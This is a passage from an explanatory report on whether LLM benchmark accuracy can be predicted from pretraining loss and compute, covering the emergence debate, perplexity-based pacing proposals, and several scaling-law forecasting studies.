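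Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from pretraining loss mostly because of the wrong options. As a model grows, it gives more probability to sensible text in general, including plausible wrong options, but the probability of any particular wrong option may rise or fall. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this change, because it depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. To predict a multiple-choice score, researchers would therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with model size.

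### The dispute over emergence

Both effects bear on an argument about emergence, the pattern in which accuracy stays near chance in small models and rises sharply beyond some size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, the academic questions of MMLU and the word-meaning test WiC. GPT-3 had stayed close to chance on WiC at every size, but Google's PaLM, another left-to-right model, did clearly better at 540 billion parameters.

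If abilities really appear this way, they are hard to predict from falling loss. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. In their account, loss per token improves smoothly with model size, but a metric that requires a perfect answer makes the improvement look sharp, as in the exact-match table.

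"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in accuracy depend on the metric, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped at the larger sizes when only exact matches counted. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved gradually. A larger test set also revealed that small models were right slightly more often than chance. A short test can miss such a weak ability, since a model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

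The team then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that included many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of the claimed abilities there had appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. By choosing a strict enough metric, the team also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

The evidence is strong for tasks with long answers but weaker for the sharp rise in GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition. Those answers are numbers below 200, which GPT-3's tokenizer normally stores as one token, so there are not several token probabilities to multiply. The jump might still have a gradual cause. Adding two numbers takes several steps inside the network, and an error in any step makes the answer wrong. There was also no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steep but continuous rise across that gap would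 look like a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a more direct rejoinder in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss instead of model size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam collection and school maths problems in both languages, models scored at about chance level until their loss fell to roughly 2.2, and improved steadily after that. On the two exam collections, they then replaced accuracy with smoother metrics, including the Brier score. For a question with several options, that score is

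Brier score = sum over the options of (probability given − correct value)²

where the correct value is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a model that gives four options 25% each scores 0.75. The turning point at a loss of about 2.2 was still there.

This complicates the claim that emergence is only a matter of metrics, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used the same Brier score to make jumps disappear on BIG-Bench tasks. Both results can be right, as the tasks were different. The 2024 study of multiple-choice scoring suggests another way to reconcile them. The Brier score is smooth, but it depends on how much probability the wrong options get, so the probability of the right answer could have been rising well before the turning point. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved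 even among small models whose accuracy was close to chance.

So a jump in accuracy doesn't show that there was no improvement among the smaller models. The jump can still matter a great deal to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run and an almost correct sum is still wrong. Exact match is the right metric for many purposes, so forecasters have to account for its sharp rises. Attempts to do this by fitting a formula that predicts accuracy from loss have had mixed success.

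### Models with equal loss

If premise 2 is right, we should be able to predict how well a model performs from its loss, without knowing its size. Du and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They evaluated copies saved at many points in training and compared those that had reached the same loss. A small model needs far more tokens than a large one to reach a given loss, but on each of twelve test sets the three sizes fell on practically the same curve of score against loss. The larger models did better because they had a lower loss. This fits the view of one co-author, Zhipu founder Tang Jie, that the industry pays too much attention to parameter counts.

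Lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy within one family of dense models that share a tokenizer, training text and training method. The link is weaker between models of different designs. Jelassi and colleagues found that their sparse models were better at trivia than their dense models of equal perplexity. Tay and colleagues found that a deeper T5 scored almost two points higher after fine-tuning than a wider one with nearly the same loss.

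Liu, Xie and colleagues found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in accuracy on downstream tasks. They trained BERT-style models on artificial text produced by known rules. Because they knew the true probability of every token, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and check that their models had reached it. After that point, any further gain on downstream tasks couldn't come from better prediction. Downstream accuracy still changed when they trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm.

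The researchers' explanation is that many different settings of the weights give the same predictions on the pretraining text, but some contain more useful internal representations than others. In an extreme case, a network that works like a lookup table could predict the masked words perfectly, yet its representations would be useless for a later task. Accuracy was higher in models whose loss rose only a little when the researchers nudged the weights, a property called flatness. Ordinary training methods tend to find flat solutions. According to this explanation, large models have an advantage that doesn't show up in their loss.

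That seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found no advantage for size at equal loss, but the experiments covered different conditions. Liu and colleagues studied models that had learned their artificial text as well as possible. Language models trained on real text are still improving, and while they are, differences in how well they predict may outweigh all other factors.

The choice of training text is a more practical problem. Suppose 98% of the tokens in a test text are ordinary prose and 2% are worked mathematics. One model improves its loss on the mathematics from 1.0 to 0.5, which lowers its average loss by 0.01. Another lowers its loss only on the prose, by 0.01. Their average losses are practically the same, but only the first has become much better at mathematics. A developer can produce the first kind of model by adding mathematics to the training text, and the average loss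 will barely show the improvement.

Different training text can also change the loss without changing the skill that a test measures. NVIDIA's smallest GPT-2-style model predicted Wikipedia articles much better than OpenAI's model of the same shape, most likely because only NVIDIA had trained on Wikipedia. But the two models were roughly level on LAMBADA after adjusting for different scoring rules.

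### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 on OpenAI's own models is the most ambitious use of loss as a measure of ability. Most developers keep their loss figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He reports the log-perplexity of each base model, meaning the model as it is after pretraining, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. The figure is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model able to produce new mathematics.

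In the theory behind the post, prediction and compression are the same thing. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, and the number of bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If the figures are per token, GPT-3.5 could compress a million tokens of this code to about 179 kilobytes, and the recent model to about 137. To save those bits, a model has to learn the regularities in the code, from trivial ones, such as closing a bracket, to ones that require working out what a function is for. Pachocki thinks the many techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this process.

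Differences that look small on this scale add up over long texts. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token. Over 100 tokens it comes to 15, so the model gives a typical passage of that length about three million times as much probability as before. (Its chance of writing working code doesn't rise by anything like that factor, because a programmer can write most functions in many ways.)

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes a rare loss curve, revealing three very strong internal models") summarises the practical case for using perplexity. Perplexity covers a wide range of abilities with one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks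 of its own. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that these might include a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. The date fits OpenAI's recent trend. At the pace Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in roughly two and a half to four months.

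The link between perplexity and models' abilities is less well supported. Pachocki's evidence is a series of models that became both better predictors and more useful over four years, but many other things about them changed in that time. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still correlates with perceived performance, but also notes that it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

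*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki names: laboratories are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from evaluations that people can act on, it does not account for progress outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The floor is the loss of an ideal predictor, the constant E in DeepMind's formula. If it is 0.5 for this code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. We would probably expect rather different gains in ability in the two cases.

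### Equal loss, very different scores

Mowshowitz considers perplexity useful but has two main objections. Perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", and its scores depend on tokenizers, datasets and training methods that differ between model families.

The second objection may apply even within OpenAI's series. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as many vocabulary entries as GPT-4's. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o's figure would look worse than it should, and part of the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025 could be an artefact. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits it has little held-out code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

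There is better evidence for the objection that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. In replying to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures alongside scores on a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of one that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
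|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
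| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so Anthropic's 0.279 doesn't mean its models predict better than OpenAI's. The index scores also slightly favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings.

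GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three but scores 12 points below o3. o3 scores higher because it, like o1, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught both models to reason at length before answering. A limit on how low a model's loss could be would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The three Sonnet models show a smaller effect of the same kind, gaining 10.5 points at constant loss.

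Lower loss may still help. Among the seven Claude models from June 2026 on, those with lower loss score higher on the index, except for one pair. But the index also rose with time, from 169.9 in June to 186.3 in November. Later models benefited from both better pretraining and more recent reinforcement learning, and with so few models we can't tell how much each contributed.

Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster than in 2022 to 2025, depending on how one fits the trend, but neither Epoch's index nor one that METR maintains shows a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report reviewed by an editor, describes a possible explanation by three METR researchers. They think that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that improving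 this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. If they are right, OpenAI's models improved mainly in loss during some periods and mainly in their use of output tokens during others, while the indexes, which let models write as much as they need, reflected both.

The idea makes sense because the exact-match formula treats every wrong token as final. A model that reasons before answering can notice and correct an error, so its success no longer depends on choosing ten correct tokens in a row. But METR offered this hypothesis after the fact, in a type of note that it says is less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. A given fall in loss also need not always raise the index by the same number of points.

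A very capable model can also have a high loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on normal text is infinite, but it could do almost any job. If the model instead gave each of those tokens a probability of e^(−100), and one token in a thousand contained a Z, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. On OpenAI's scale, that would raise a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.86, close to GPT-4.5's, without making it meaningfully less capable.

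机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add another training objective, and get a worse loss without harming the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so making it worse would cost the company almost nothing. This possibility matters mainly for regulation. For anyone studying premise 2, loss is informative as long as developers are trying to lower it.

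### How much improves when perplexity doesn't

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that ability can rise at constant loss, but it is one case from one company. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect across developers. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It includes every such model that had a score on Epoch's index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the hardware.

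Ivanov ran each base model on text published after every model's training data ended, so that none of them could have seen it, and corrected the perplexities for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a straight-line formula:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

The constant c is the number of points gained per year by models whose perplexity stays the same. Its estimated value is 6.9, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Ivanov then calculated that the best open-weight reasoning models, whatever their perplexity, had improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

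Ord criticised the OpenAI chart partly because it uses code, and recent models were trained on more code than older ones. Ivanov's data suggest that the use of code matters little, at least for open models. Perplexities on code, web text and a third mixture were strongly correlated, and the estimate was about the same with each. The formula also fits well, since perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores.

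The calculation doesn't quite show that half of progress comes from pretraining and half from what follows. The 6.9 points describe all 19 models, while the 13.3 describe only the best ones at each date, so they aren't parts of a single total. The release date also stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering perplexity. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also changes to the pretraining text that made models better at maths without affecting their average loss. Newer models also tend to have lower perplexity, which makes it hard to separate the effect of perplexity from the effect of time with only 19 models. When Ivanov used only one developer's models, the estimate moved more, though it stayed within the margins of error.

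The sample contains only reasoning models, so the estimate also misses the largest known gain at constant loss, which came from the step from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, more than three times the yearly gain predicted by Ivanov's formula.

Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity, as Pachocki proposes, could at most halve the speed of progress if the estimate carries over to the leading closed models, which is "far from given". But a cap would give developers a strong reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, and the old rate of 6.9 points might no longer apply. The rate could also fall if reinforcement learning needs ever better base models to work on. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, but they say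 it is unclear how much progress in that later training depends on progress in pretraining.

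## Predicting a larger model's accuracy from smaller ones

Ivanov's formula describes existing models. Predicting a model's score before it is trained requires premise 3, that the relations between size, loss and accuracy continue beyond the sizes tested. The cleanest tests of this premise stay within one family of models. Researchers train small models with a single recipe, fit a curve to their scores, and compare the curve's prediction with the score of a larger model left out of the fit.

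In several such tests, forecasts were within a few points of the actual score for models trained with up to 200 times as much compute as the largest model used to make the forecast. They were most accurate for averages over many tasks and for some single tasks. They were far off for other tasks, and a reanalysis of one of the studies found a predictable curve on only 18 of 46 tasks.

### Two steps: compute to loss, then loss to accuracy

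Small models often score at chance on a hard task, so their accuracy gives no trend to extend. Their loss still improves with size, so most methods first predict the larger model's loss, then use a second curve to convert it into accuracy.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Their first formula is DeepMind's, rewritten in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

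L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) / C^η

The second gives the share of wrong answers:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × L)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls.

The first step worked very well. From five runs with at most 411 million parameters, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, although it took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. The second step needed more. They added a run with 1.4 billion parameters and then forecast the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute as everything in the fit. The table shows the relative error, |forecast − actual| / actual:

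| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. If a model got 35% of those questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of 7% or 63%, and neither would be much use. The average across tasks is easier to predict because a task on which the model does better than predicted can offset one on which it does worse.

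Luck must also have helped with the best result, a relative error of 0.05%. If the true average error rate was 50%, the forecast missed by 0.025 percentage points. But an average over 17 tasks, each with a standard error of one point, has a standard error of 0.24 points from the choice of questions alone. The forecast also depended heavily on the largest run in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the relative error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

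Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses a loss closer to the task, based on the log-likelihood of a benchmark's correct answers. It first fits a straight line between training compute and this log-likelihood, using runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. It then fits an S-shaped curve from the log-likelihood to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute but had different training text and a different tokenizer. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, some 3,800 times as many as the largest run in the first fit. The method slightly underestimated the model's score on ARC Challenge.

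Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar method on eight tasks. Their task loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, and their two formulas are

task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − L₀)))

The second curve runs from b, roughly the chance level, up to a ceiling of a + b. L₀ is the loss at the halfway point and k sets the steepness.

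They fitted the curves to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, these models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute to train as the largest of the small runs. On four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, both predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. Across all eight tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

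For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper also gives the relative error of each step separately, along with results for two noisier tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande:

| Task | Predicted loss | Accuracy, given the true loss | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
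| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

The two errors add up on ARC Challenge and largely cancel on BoolQ, so an accurate final forecast doesn't mean that both steps were accurate. The effect of an error in the loss also depends on where the model is on the S-shaped curve. Suppose the curve runs from 25% to 100% with k = 10. At the halfway point, predicting a loss that is 0.02 too high lowers the accuracy forecast by 3.7 points. When the loss is 0.5 above that point, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error lowers the forecast by about 0.1 points.

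Bhagia and colleagues suggest a warning sign that developers can check before they train the large model. They measured how much a task's loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. Across ten tasks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. But most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which has both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Across the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.33.

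They also tried replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text, which gave better forecasts for the two ARC tests and worse ones for HellaSwag. They recommend task loss in general, but a forecaster can't tell which loss will work better for a given task before knowing the larger model's accuracy.

### One step: compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

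−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy on a scale from chance (0) to a perfect score (1):

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This formula has only two constants but gives an S-shaped curve. If a model scores 4% and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, the next five scores are 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. The gains grow at first and then shrink.

The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, using only scores at least 5 points above chance because lower scores were too noisy. They then used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions, 2.6 on LAMBADA and 5.6 on GSM8K.

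On the same models, two-step methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average. They matched the small models well but extrapolated worse, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies. (In that comparison the direct formula's average miss is 1.5 points instead of 2.0, so the size of its advantage is approximate.)

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy in one step, and missed by more than 30 points. However, they were extrapolating to 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of their small runs, which is much harder than extrapolating to 6.7 times. The choice of formula also matters, because a poor one can seem accurate over a short range.

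OpenAI tested a similar power law under harder conditions by registering its forecast before GPT-4 had finished training. OpenAI predicted the average log pass rate on programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it extrapolated from models with a thousandth of the compute, and noted that results on single problems can get worse with size even when the average improves smoothly.

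### Extending NVIDIA's LAMBADA scores

NVIDIA's GPT-2-style models show how much a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Their LAMBADA accuracy rose from 61.7% at 2.5 billion parameters to 66.5% at 8.3 billion, or 2.8 points per doubling. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, is 1.03 doublings further on, so a straight line gives

66.5 + 1.03 × 2.8 = 69.4%

The published score is 68.0%, so the line was 1.4 points too high. The line can't be right for all model sizes, since it passes 100% at about 37 trillion parameters.

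For models that don't have a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Krajewski and colleagues use a second formula:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

All three NVIDIA models and Turing-NLG trained on 157 billion tokens, so the B/D^β term is the same for each of them. We can therefore write the formula as

accuracy = K × e^(−A/N^α)

where K is the score of an infinitely large model trained on that much text. Below are forecasts with three different ceilings. Every curve passes through NVIDIA's last two scores, and the one with a ceiling of 72% also passes through the score of the smallest model.

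| Curve | 17 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 69.4% | 78.7% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 69.2% | 76.6% |
| Ceiling of 80% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Ceiling of 72% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

At 17 billion parameters, the curves' forecasts are within 1.2 points of each other. Turing-NLG's score at that size has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and NVIDIA's scores are uncertain too, so the result barely helps us choose between the curves. Turing-NLG's score is closest to the curve with the lowest ceiling. But that curve relies on NVIDIA's smallest model, and if a poor learning rate lowered that model's score, the ceiling is too low. At 175 billion parameters, the forecasts are 8 points apart.

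GPT-3, which is that size, scored 76.2% zero-shot, almost exactly what the curve with a ceiling of 100% gives. The match is probably a coincidence, since GPT-3 was trained on different text and nearly twice as many tokens.

A fairer check stays within the GPT-3 series, in which every model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Fitting the formula to the seven smaller models gives a ceiling of about 76% and a forecast of about 75% for the largest. If we fix the ceiling at 100%, the forecast is about 84%, almost 8 points too high. Accuracy was therefore predictable here, but only with a ceiling below 100% to allow for the fixed amount of training text. Choosing the right curve is also easier when the largest model's accuracy is already known.

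### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' results. On 18 tasks (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 had irregular patterns. On some, accuracy fell as the loss improved, or changed direction. Others had a sudden jump, no trend, or too much noise to be useful.

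The curves also depended on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, which is filtered English web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss when it was measured on computer code. This is probably because the C4 models were trained on little code, so they had to be quite strong to match a RedPajama model's loss on it. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group appeared to be ahead.

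The experimental setup also affected whether a trend appeared. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these results with a second set of models, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both projects used. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models, but only because their losses were too close together. A trend appeared in the first set, whose losses covered a wider range.

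### How the two sides fit together

The optimistic studies and the reanalysis partly measured different things:

| Study | Target's compute ÷ largest run in the fit | Tasks | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 24 | Average of 17 | 0.05–2.94% of the error rate |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 (first step) | ARC Challenge | Slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 80 and 200 | 8 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
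| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 | 12 | 2.0 points on average |

Task selection explains much of the difference. Gadre and colleagues averaged only the tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by at least 10 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted all 46 tasks, including some, such as MMLU, on which nearly all the models were close to guessing. A flat line on those tasks means that the models were too small, and larger ones might still improve in a regular way. But selection can't explain all of the difference, because CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 tasks in the average and still followed an irregular curve.

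The 39% figure also reflects a strict definition. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a steep S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia and colleagues fit that kind of curve. Both positions are reasonable, because an S-shaped curve describes the scores well once some models are on the steep part, but if all of them are still on the flat part, many curves fit equally well and give very different forecasts.

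Changing a test's format can move models off the flat part of the accuracy curve. Bhagia and colleagues' accurate MMLU forecast was for the easier of two formats, which scored each option by the probability the model gave its full text. The more familiar format lists the options and asks for a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters.

Sensitivity to the validation text matters most when developers compare models trained on different data. Developers can avoid that problem if they train every size on the same text and only want to predict how the next larger model will do, although the other sources of error remain. For models trained this way, the evidence supports premise 3 for loss, and for accuracy on tasks with many questions where the small models already score clearly above chance. The evidence is much weaker for a single skill that no small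 model has yet shown, though a forecast would often be most valuable there.

### Giving small models part of the answer

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address that harder case by making the test easier. They might show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H. The researchers fit one formula to all sizes and hint levels:

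accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In the formula, help can substitute for compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, half a unit of help would raise accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given 1.5 units of help would score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²³. Helping small models can therefore let researchers measure the steep part of the curve, which those models would never reach unaided.

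The main test used Delphi, a family of open models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, every model trained with less than 10²² operations scored 2% or less without help, while the largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%. The teacher method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations improved it by only one point.

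van Adrichem and colleagues also tested released chat models on competition mathematics and other hard questions. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, an ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which really scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families in the main comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

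That comparison favours hints because it left out the cases in which every model already scored above zero, which give an ordinary curve more usable data to fit. The method also needs correct worked solutions, and for the Delphi forecasts it needed repeated training runs. When the researchers used one random seed per model size where possible, the average error was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when they averaged over several seeds. Even so, forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute from models that could hardly solve a single problem is a real advance on the earlier methods.

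### Learning to forecast from other training runs

The methods described so far assume a particular formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecast instead. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, which preserve details that are lost when the loss is averaged.

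On new runs, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The network was also more accurate than the curves on models of up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than any it had learned from. The ranges it gives with its forecasts were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time.

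But this is different from predicting a large model's accuracy from smaller ones. The network predicts the rest of a training run from its first 20%, so a developer has to complete a fifth of the large run first. The S-shaped curves did not use the run's own early scores, which account for most of the network's advantage. Hu and colleagues found that a version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement.

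Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for a better predictor of downstream performance than average loss. They give a model an expert's solution to a task and record, for example, how often the expert's next word is among the model's five most probable choices. A model that can't yet solve the task may still predict the expert's words better than a weaker model does.

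They tested this on a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, using the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. Forecasts from the new measures were typically off by 2.4 points across ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten tasks. On HellaSwag their error was 0.3 points, against 9.4 for loss, but on ARC-Easy it was 4.9, against 0.1 for loss.

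Patel and colleagues haven't tested whether these curves extend from one model size to another, but they have used small models for the easier task of predicting which of two training texts would produce the better large model. With models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, they chose correctly for more than 85% of the pairs. A developer choosing training data may need only this ranking, which can be right even when the predicted scores are wrong.

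### How small can the experiments be?

All these methods would need less compute if the small models could be tiny. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined how small models can be and still follow the scaling law for loss. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The law appeared even at the smallest sizes, but only after an unusually thorough search for good training settings. When they tried 4 settings per size they saw no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate it reliably. The law became clear with 64 settings, and the estimate became accurate with 256.

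Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A poorly tuned series can therefore have its largest errors at the small end, and these affect the fitted curve and the forecast. Searching many settings is practical because tiny models take little compute to train. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

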